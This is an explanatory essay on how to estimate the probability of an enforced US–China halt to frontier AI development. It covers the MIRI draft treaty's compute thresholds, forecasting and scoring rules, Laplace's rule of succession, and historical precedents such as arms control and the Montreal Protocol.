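# Estimating the probability of a global halt to AI development

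## What a probability of a global AI halt refers to

A global AI halt is an enforced stop, covering at least the United States and China, to developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than those that already exist. Proponents mostly worry that developers could not control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other citizens signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Advocates concede that a halt would delay useful technology, give up the American lead in AI, and require inspection powers that governments could abuse.

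No government or group of governments has ever stopped the development of a leading general-purpose technology worldwide, but people still estimate the probability of a global AI halt. Some look at how often states have given up other technologies. Others break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities, use prediction market prices, or ask experienced forecasters and specialists.

A probability of "a halt" has no clear meaning until its author defines the event, whatever method they used. One person's 3% may refer to a verified treaty that is in force by 2030 and lasts for decades, while another's 40% may refer to any six-month stop that Washington and Beijing order before 2050. These two people need not disagree, and to compare their numbers a reader has to know which countries take part, which activity stops, whether anyone enforces the stop, how long it lasts and by what date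 it must begin.

### Fixing the event

The most complete answer to these questions is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and specifies what states would have to do, including numerical thresholds. The researchers offer most of those numbers as best guesses, but a forecaster who assigns a probability to this treaty is at least forecasting something definite.

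The draft starts with the United States and China, which would form an executive council and decide by consensus, and it aims for every other state to join. Membership matters because developers outside a pause could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both powers without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before another developer did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) instead covers a scenario in which the NATO states and China sign while some weaker states stay outside. The same forecaster will therefore give a lower probability to a question that requires "all major AI powers" to join than to one that requires two signatures.

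It is hard to define which activity a halt would stop. Developers build a model by training it, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers and is usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The MIRI draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the limit. People could still use existing models.

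A ceiling on computation does not by itself stop progress, however. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that continued for four years under a fixed ceiling, a permitted run could reach a capability that would have needed 81 times as many operations at the start. Finke likewise argues that better data and algorithms would still bring improvement under a ceiling set below the scale in common use. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and more powerful AI chips. A treaty with the ceiling but not the research restrictions would slow AI development without halting it in the sense defined above, though a journalist might well call it a halt.

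States could obey even the full draft without achieving its purpose. According to the draft, models trained at the ceiling are expected to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any such agreement takes effect. So a forecaster has to choose between estimating the probability that states adopt and obey the rules and the probability that AI systems stop improving. It is far easier to check whether states have adopted and obeyed the rules.

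Enforcement also comes in degrees. Under the MIRI draft, states would have to move every cluster of AI chips stronger than 16 Nvidia H100s, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. According to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any run in the monitored range. States could demand inspections at short notice, and each power would also use its own intelligence services to watch for violations. States could respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations. Finke assumes a much weaker agreement, in which states comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. Both arrangements might satisfy a question that specifies only an "agreement", but only the MIRI draft clearly satisfies one that specifies "verified and enforced".

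A forecast of "a halt" that sets no minimum duration partly covers arrangements that might collapse within a year. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, and they doubt that five years would be enough. Yet their draft lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice. Finke surveyed comparable treaties and found that none names the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses; they mostly regulate how a single state leaves. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely resume. He also recommends a notice period for withdrawal of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. However, developers who expect a limit to expire on a fixed date can spend the interval preparing to race.

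The MIRI draft does not give a date, so a forecaster has to add one. A later date raises the probability, since a steady 2% chance each year compounds to about 18% over ten years and about 33% over twenty. The date also affects what a halt would achieve. Scher and colleagues argue that once developers have trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, a ban on training is not enough, and governments must control the use of models as well. Many people care about whether a halt would happen before the point of no return, after which it would be too late to prevent catastrophe. Nobody knows when that point falls, so a judge could not easily decide whether a halt had come before it.

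### Events that go by similar names

News reports and arguments confuse several events that differ on almost every count above. This matters because a probability for one of them seldom applies to another. But if every way A can happen is also a way B can happen, the probability of B is an upper limit on the probability of A.

| Event | Who must comply | What stops | Does a global AI halt imply it? |
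|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | One developer | Its own training or part of it | Only if "pause" includes a stop under compulsion |
| Release restriction | One or more developers | Public access to a model | No: development can stop while old models stay on sale |
| US–China transparency treaty | Two governments and their developers | Nothing; they disclose information | Usually, if the halt rests on a treaty with verification |
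| Verified global halt | At least the United States and China, with their developers | Development of more capable systems | It is one, with inspection added |

If a question about a transparency treaty counts any US–China agreement that obliges both sides to disclose training runs, the MIRI draft would satisfy it, because the draft includes that duty. A 30% forecast for the treaty then only sets an upper limit of 30% on the chance of the MIRI agreement. Estimating that chance also requires the probability that a transparency treaty, if one is reached, would include a halt. If that probability is one in ten, the chance of the MIRI agreement is 3%. Someone who gives the halt a 3% chance must give the treaty at least 3%, but could give it as much as 90%.

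Small changes in wording can break the containment. If the question asked for a treaty "limited to" transparency, the MIRI agreement would resolve it No, and the 30% would no longer be an upper bound on the agreement's probability. Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question ends in Yes or No, therefore deserve as much attention as the forecast itself. Two differently worded treaty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus illustrate this.

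Company pauses and release restrictions are further from a global halt. A laboratory may postpone a training run while its rivals carry on. A government may issue an order to a single developer, as the US government did with its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models. A company that keeps a powerful model for internal use has restricted release without slowing development, since its staff can use the model to build the next one. Such events may make a halt more likely by showing that someone is willing to hold back, or less likely if politicians conclude that the companies have the problem under control. In either case they are evidence about a halt, and a forecaster has to justify how much they change the estimate.

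### What a forecaster means by 10%

The 10% in "a 10% chance of a global halt by 2040" is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the halt given what they know. The probability of a coin landing heads or of an insurance claim can be a long-run frequency, but this one can't, because there will be only one history of AI in the coming decades. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% would consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the halt happens by 2040. Two reasonable people can hold different degrees of belief because they know different things or weigh them differently.

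Degrees of belief still have to be coherent, which means, among other things, that nobody may give a ten-year halt a higher probability than a halt of any length (the containment rule). They should also be calibrated over many forecasts, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability occurs. The outcome of a single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

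The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A person who forecasts a 15% chance of a halt scores 0.0225 if there is no halt and 0.7225 if there is one. Forecasting 50% for every event always gives a score of 0.25.

Let p be the true chance of the event and f the forecast. With probability p the score is (1 − f)², and with probability 1 − p it is f². Averaging the two and rearranging gives

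expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's own uncertainty, so no forecasting skill can remove it. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance. It is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster who wants a good score does best to report their honest belief.

If the true chance of a halt is 5% and a forecaster says 15%, the unavoidable part of the expected score is 0.0475 and the error adds 0.01. Saying 1% instead would add only 0.0016, although the fivefold difference between 1% and 5% could well decide whether a foundation funds a campaign.

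A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives 5%, another gives 15%, and the deadline passes without a halt. The 5% forecaster gets the better score, but this would happen 95% of the time if the true chance were 5% and 85% of the time if it were 15%. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would become only about 53% confident in the lower number. If a halt did occur, the same observer would become 75% confident in the higher one. If the true chance is 5%, the forecasters would need about 76 independent questions of this kind before the expected difference in their average scores reached two standard errors. There won't be that many such questions, so trust in a probability for a global halt has to rest on other evidence, such as the forecaster's record on other political questions or the quality of the argument.

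### Chances with conditions attached

Many of the figures in circulation are conditional probabilities, but people drop the condition when they repeat them. The unconditional probability of a halt covers every way the future might go, while a conditional probability is the chance of a halt given that some other event has happened. Two common conditions in this debate are a warning shot, meaning a visible AI incident, short of global catastrophe, that could change political opinion, and a large campaign for a halt. MIRI cites both kinds of trigger in response to the objection that states lack the will to act. It argues that a crisis or near miss might prompt rapid action, as might a surge of popular support or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers.

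Suppose, for illustration, that a serious warning shot has a 30% chance of occurring before the deadline, and that a halt has a 20% chance if it occurs and a 2% chance if it does not. The unconditional chance of a halt is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 7.4%. Two people who share these beliefs could quote 20% and 7% because one is giving the conditional probability and the other the unconditional one. Estimates of AI catastrophe can cause the same confusion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if somebody develops AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. Anyone who doubts that such AI will be developed has to lower the estimate accordingly.

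A global halt may be much more likely in futures with a large campaign than in those without one, even if the campaign contributes little, because alarming incidents tend to produce both large campaigns and governments willing to act. If the chance of a halt is 8% with a large campaign and 4% without one, a donor cannot conclude that funding a campaign would raise the chance by four percentage points. The donor needs to estimate how much the campaign itself changes the chance, with the incidents held fixed, and that effect is usually smaller.

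### What the number is for

People want to estimate the probability of a halt largely to compare it with the chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, before superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues think AI developers are not on track to do this, and regard a halt as the only acceptable plan. Others hope AI systems can do much of the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause, or none, might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be neither capable nor trustworthy enough to do this work.

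In a rough model, humanity avoids catastrophe if either a timely halt occurs, with chance h, or researchers solve alignment without one, with independent chance a. Raising h by one percentage point then raises the overall chance of safety by 1 − a points. That is 0.2 points for an optimist who puts a at 80% and 0.9 points for a pessimist who puts it at 10%, so the pessimist may rationally work for a halt that both consider unlikely. The model is too crude to settle any real choice, since a halt would be worth little if alignment research did not advance during it. It also leaves out how far a given amount of money or effort can move either chance, which could easily matter more than the current chances. But it does explain why people who agree that a halt probably won't happen argue so heatedly over whether its chance is 2% or 10%.

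As of 5 December 2026, none of the recent moves to slow or govern AI development is a global halt, because none obliges developers in both the United States and China to stop building more capable systems. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Their proposals depend on cooperation among rivals and on some regulation, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from President Donald Trump among the obstacles. Later that month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi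 calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's short record of the meeting does little to clarify the phrase. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The same day OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. The UK Prime Minister's Office also announced that day that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure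 of risks and independent checks.

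## Estimates from base rates and historical analogies

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. Forecasters who start with the base rate before considering the details of the case take the outside view. No global AI halt has occurred, so dividing the number of past halts by the number of years gives a probability of zero, which is far too confident. A forecaster can make a better estimate by using a formula for events that have never happened, or by looking at how often states have given up other technologies.

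### Counting when the count is zero

The formula comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the chance that the sun would rise the next day. Applied to a halt, it starts from the assumption that a halt has the same chance p of beginning in any given year, and that nobody knows p. Before any evidence arrives, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each year without a halt then makes high values of p less believable, because the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Scaling this curve so that the area under it equals one gives the updated distribution of p, which is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next k years are quiet too is the average of (1 − p)^k over that distribution:

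(n + 1) ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n+k) dp = (n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that a halt begins at some point in the next k years:

k / (n + k + 1).

For a single year this is 1/(n + 2), the usual form of Laplace's rule of succession.

The estimated chance of a halt in the next four years depends on when the forecaster starts counting. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Three full years have passed since then without a halt, so counting from the letter gives n = 3 and a chance of 4/8, or 50%. If the forecaster instead counts from 1956, when AI research began as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop, n = 70 and the chance is 4/75, or about 5%.

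With n = 3, the chance of a halt in the first year is 20%. Keeping that chance constant for all four years would give a 59% chance of a halt. That is too high, because each year without a halt should lower the estimate for the next, as *A toy model for technological existential risk* explains for a similar problem. Under the full formula, the chance of no halt in four years is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 1/2, so the chance of a halt is also one half.

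### Why the start date matters so much

A gap between 5% and 50% is too wide to be useful, and the rule gives no way to choose between the two estimates. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event became significantly more likely. Nuclear war, for example, was impossible until two countries had nuclear weapons. This makes 1956 a poor starting point for estimating the probability of a halt. Hardly anyone wanted to stop AI research in 1962, so the absence of a halt that year is almost no evidence of what governments would do if many people did want one. Starting in 2023 avoids this problem but leaves only three observations, so the estimate mostly reflects Laplace's prior assumption about p.

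With n = 0, Laplace's rule gives 50%, so someone applying it on the day of the open letter would have given even odds to a global halt within a year. People who followed politics did not believe that. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* identifies the rule's main flaw as leaving out everything a forecaster already knew at the start, which nearly always makes unprecedented events look too likely.

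Other priors, or starting distributions, change the estimates, but not all of them fix the flaw. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that a uniform distribution over probabilities is not uniform over odds, so "knowing nothing" depends on the scale the forecaster uses. Jeffreys designed his prior to give the same answer on every scale, but it still gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first period.

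Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the length of each trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while a colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 10/21, or 48%. They have the same evidence but different priors, because a uniform prior on the chance per decade is not equivalent to a uniform prior on the chance per year. Sevilla and Erdil therefore model the event as arriving at an unknown rate and choose a prior that stays the same whether time is measured in days or decades. That prior gives no usable answer when the event has never happened, so they add one imaginary occurrence. After T years without the event, the chance of it happening in the next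 t years is then t/(T + t). They warn that this works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, and both conditions hold for a count that starts in 2023.

The most useful repair, proposed in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is to choose the first-year chance from relevant reference classes, or from common sense where there are none, and then add a number M to the denominator so that the rule gives that chance. If a forecaster puts the chance of a halt in the first year at 2%, M is 48 and the four-year formula becomes 4/(n + 53).

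| Start of the count | Quiet years | Laplace | Jeffreys | Time-invariant | First-year chance of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: open letter on a pause | 3 | 50% | 33% | 57% | 7% |
| 2000: computer scientist Bill Joy calls for giving up the most dangerous technologies | 26 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 5% |
| 1956: start of AI research | 70 | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

*Chance that a global AI halt begins in the next four years, by start date and prior.*

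The start date matters much less in the last column. The tenfold gap between the 1956 and 2023 estimates came from combining a short record with an implausible prior, and a sensible prior reduces it to about twofold. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests averaging over several plausible start dates, which here gives roughly 5%.

The repaired rule still treats p as constant, although the pressure for a halt and the money against it have both grown enormously since 2023. It also counts only complete halts, so the laboratories' endorsement of a slower pace in September 2026 and the Trump–Xi "guardrails" do not raise its estimate. A sceptic could also object that a smooth prior gives no weight to the possibility that a halt will not happen under any foreseeable government. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes the same point about the sun, arguing that even in Laplace's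 day "always rises" and "never rises" deserved special weight. If a forecaster gives even odds to p being exactly zero and otherwise follows Laplace, the four-year estimate starts at 40%. Three years without a halt lower it to 10%, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule alone, and seventy lower it to less than 0.1%.

Such objections are old. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces the rule from Thomas Bayes through Laplace and records the ridicule it drew from critics such as John Venn and John Maynard Keynes. Their complaint matters here because the rule by itself gives anything from 5% to 50%, and the repaired version gives whatever the chosen first-year chance implies. The 2% therefore needs justification, and the obvious evidence is how often states have given up technologies they wanted.

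### What states have given up before

The usual candidates differ in almost everything except that somebody held back.

| Case | Who held back, and from what | How fast | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Biologists, from certain gene-splicing experiments | About a year from first concerns to the 1974 appeal | About seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules |
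| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states, from developing or stockpiling biological weapons | Four years from the British proposal of 1968 to signature in 1972 | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost two decades |
| Partial nuclear test ban | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain, from tests in the air, under water and in space | Five years from a 1958 moratorium to the 1963 treaty | Still in force; testing moved underground |
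| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | All members except five, from acquiring nuclear weapons | About three years of drafting, to 1968 | Still in force; nine states now have the weapons |
| Human reproductive cloning | Dozens of governments, from cloning people | Weeks to a few years after the 1997 announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep | Nearly thirty years |
| Montreal Protocol | Eventually every state, from making chemicals that destroy ozone | Two years from the discovery of the ozone hole to signature in 1987 | Still in force |
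| COVID-19 restrictions | Most governments, from ordinary travel and gatherings | About three months in early 2020 | A few weeks to almost three years |

None of these cases is a small-scale version of an AI halt. Whether they raise or lower the estimate depends on which features made restraint possible and how far AI shares them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied successful and failed attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity to the present. They found that states first weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. Whether a ban then holds depends on clear lines, on states being able to comply and check each other's compliance, and on how few states must agree. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern, since commanders had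 little use for weapons that might infect their own troops. Its wording is the closest to a halt to AI development because it bans development, not just use. Permanently blinding lasers also fit the pattern, and Scher and colleagues cite the protocol against them as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology. However, that protocol bans using and transferring the lasers and does not mention developing them.

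When a weapon was valuable to them, the great powers limited related activities rather than the weapon itself. The test ban stopped fallout, but both superpowers kept improving their warheads through underground tests. The NPT let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. A global AI halt would require the United States and China, which lead in AI, to stop improving a technology that both expect to use in war. The nearest nuclear equivalent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have placed all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, but it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both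 gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that plans for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles, and argues that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

Historical precedents look even less favorable to a halt when commercial value is considered. Cloning people would have made little money for anyone, so governments could ban it at almost no cost, and the United States has never needed a federal law against it. The Montreal Protocol did restrict an industry, but a small one that could sell substitutes. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the market for the banned chemicals, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Those figures measure different things, and Scher's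 own guess is that AI is about 30 times larger. The DNA moratorium paused research that had hardly any industry behind it. COVID-19 restrictions are the exception, since governments accepted a fall of about 3% in world output in 2020.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for restraint where the stakes were large. It examines geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, and estimates the benefits forgone at hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet nobody has done it at scale, largely because climate scientists and activists opposed even research. But that taboo was fragile, and after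 the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of its evidence, which is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, whereas AI companies expect to be paid. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, far sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant, so politicians will find regulation harder to support.

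Opinions about the analogy differ most on verification. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they could help an enemy attack it. If no level of inspection does both, no deal is possible. The paper's evidence covers Iraq's weapons programmes, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. The interwar naval limits worked best because spies could count battleships without access to bases. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered things that each side could monitor on its own. The test ban, for example, covered explosions whose fallout other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which looked much like earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

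An AI halt would be hard to verify in some respects. Monitors in a data centre might learn about military projects, and the same chips serve civilian and military customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this general difficulty. Hatz lists further differences from nuclear weapons, including that software is hard to detect and that private companies do much of the work. But Scher points out that about three factories worldwide make the central component of advanced AI chips, and that large data centres draw as much power as a town. Counting chips as they leave the factory may be easier than counting warheads. A lasting halt would also need a ban on AI research, but Scher concedes that such a ban looks hard to verify and regards this as one of the plan's weak points.

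Visible harm preceded most of the fast cases. The ozone hole appeared on satellite maps, and hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients in 2020. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that diplomats proposed controls on the atomic bomb only after it had destroyed two cities, and that new technologies may offer no such demonstration in advance. Fear also mattered a great deal in the nuclear case. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and argues that such beliefs explain why states accepted unprecedented international inspections under the NPT. The DNA moratorium shows that experts can act before anyone has been hurt, but it lasted only a few months and covered a narrow set of experiments.

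AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that favours a halt. A state that gave up nuclear weapons risked losing to a rival that kept them, but Scher argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy its builder too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. This makes the problem a little more like the pandemic, where a government had reason to act whatever its neighbours did. This applies only to governments that believe in the danger, since one that expects to keep control sees superintelligence as an ordinary military advantage.

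Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that scholars can learn from it even when the two technologies differ a lot. It gives them a vocabulary for rivalry, helps them avoid schemes that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. This is a sound defence of using the analogy to design policy, but forecasters can apply a frequency from nuclear history to AI only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

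### Pauses that end and pauses that stay

Even if governments stopped AI development, the halt might last only months. Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2023 that an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good, divided technology moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became permanent. His short examples include the 1974 DNA moratorium, the 2014 American pause on "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, and partial restrictions on genetic screening in 2013. The permanent ones include the ban on nuclear tests above ground and many national bans on cloning people and on editing inheritable human genes.

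Barnett also described how a temporary stop can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension turned into a phase-out of nuclear power. In the United States, building a reactor remained legal, but regulation became so demanding that nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Barnett thought that an AI pause would tend to last because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, and because ending a pause would release years of accumulated computing power at once. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate differs somewhat from the chance of a global AI halt, because it would count regulation as heavy as America's nuclear rules but exclude a verified two-year halt.

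Barnett's division between moratoria that became permanent and those that ended is not clear-cut. He counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as permanent, but it collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty came two years later after a new negotiation. The gain-of-function pause ended in 2017, but a presidential order in 2025 again suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. Barnett also chose his cases to illustrate both outcomes, so they can't show how often either occurs.

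These cases offer a guess about why some halts last. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 wanted to resume, and within months a conference set out how they could. People who wanted to clone humans had few allies. Frontier AI resembles the DNA case in having well-funded developers eager to resume, but it resembles cloning in lacking any test that would persuade a worried public that resuming is safe. A forecaster estimating the chance of a ten-year halt should therefore multiply the chance of any halt by the chance that it lasts ten years, though history gives only weak guidance on the second number.

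### How often treaties achieve their aims

A signed treaty may fail to stop anything. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier summarise a review they published with colleagues in *PNAS* in 2022. The team gathered every quantitative evaluation they could find of treaties between more than two countries, 224 studies, and converted the results to a common scale. Only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security made no measurable progress. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit.

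In treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice under negotiators' control that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to do worse, possibly because each extra country brings another demand to weaken the text.

The MIRI draft begins with two countries and is backed by sanctions. Poirier and Hoffman associate both features with success, which is encouraging for a halt. The result on transparency is less encouraging for the hope that a US–China transparency treaty would restrain anyone by itself.

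The study is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of the studies reported enough detail for the statistical analysis, and that these covered 53 treaties. *Lessons for COP30*, a secondary account, inflates this by describing the work as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties in existence. The same article credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, so a category of treaties that fails on average can include a major success. Where few good studies exist, the lack of a measurable effect may reflect a lack of evidence. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties outside trade have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough.

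The finding is mainly evidence about whether a treaty would work, not whether states would sign one. A treaty that both powers sign and ignore does not count as a halt, so someone who gives a treaty a 6% chance and thinks half of such treaties would actually stop development should give a halt a 3% chance. Poirier and Hoffman's results are a reason to set the share of treaties that would stop development well below 100%, and to raise it for a draft with real penalties. Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI policy, has tabulated how long past treaties took to negotiate.

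### The trouble with lists of restraint

The seven cases are not a reference class, because people remembered them for ending in restraint. A base rate also requires the cases in which people considered restraint and went ahead anyway, and those are much harder to collect.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but refrained because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then investigate the promising ones. This is a reasonable way to learn why people resist such temptations, but it cannot show how often they do, because the project does not collect cases in which people gave in. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* consists largely of local restraint, with entries such as fracking "in some countries"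 and various weapons "in some countries and at some times". Local restraint on AI would leave development running elsewhere, just as France kept building nuclear plants while Italy banned them.

AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though Maas says many need much more investigation. Such lists depend on judging why people abandoned a technology. The candidates include early electric cars, on the theory that buyers around 1900 came to see petrol cars as more masculine. A critic replied that weak batteries explain the decline better. If so, the case is an ordinary commercial failure and not evidence about restraint. Decades later, projects that governments dropped because they were too expensive or did not work can look much like projects they renounced on principle.

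A bias in the opposite direction partly offsets this. People remember arms races, but weapons that nobody built leave at most some archival records. States considered or began more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which many forecasters at the time did not expect. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so any estimate of the historical frequency of restraint relies on guesses about both.

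A better denominator exists for one narrow class, formal arms control proposals. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, compiled every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates, if any, on which states signed it and it took effect. Dividing the number of agreements in force by the total gives a success rate that includes the failures. This rate still leaves out ideas that officials rejected before anyone drafted a proposal, which probably make up most failures. A global AI halt is at about that stage, since a nonprofit has written a draft but no government sponsors it. The rate for formal proposals would therefore overstate its chances.

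The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. In none of the seven cases above did two rival great powers stop developing a militarily valuable technology under mutual inspection. In two, the Montreal Protocol and the pandemic, most of the world's governments imposed costly restrictions within about two years of a visible disaster. In all seven, somebody successfully held back for at least a few months. An opponent and a supporter of a halt could each cite a different one of these counts as the outside view.

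Supporters of a pause often pick cases to match their design, which is fine when the aim is to borrow institutional ideas. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a mechanism for pausing large training runs and models it on the NPT and its inspectors, the chemical weapons ban, a voluntary export control club and Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines in record time. Operation Warp Speed is a useful example of urgency, but forecasters should not count it as a pause because its purpose was to speed up a technology.

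### What several classes can still do

A forecaster can use several reference classes rather than choosing one. They can estimate the frequency in each class and give it a weight that others can see and dispute.

Take a ten-year horizon and three classes, with figures chosen purely for illustration. The repaired version of Laplace's rule, with a 2% first-year chance and averaged over the three start dates, gives 12%. Suppose a forecaster judges that rival great powers give up a technology they both want under inspection about 3% of the time over such a period. Suppose also that governments respond to a new global danger with strong collective restrictions about 20% of the time. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% give

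0.4 × 12% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%.

Moving most of the weight to the great powers, with weights of 20%, 60% and 20%, gives 8%, and moving most of it to the collective response gives 15%. Any choice of weights gives between 3% and 20%. Someone who believes that the chance is 60%, or one in a thousand, therefore has to dispute one of the three frequencies or point to something particular about AI in the coming decade that the history leaves out.

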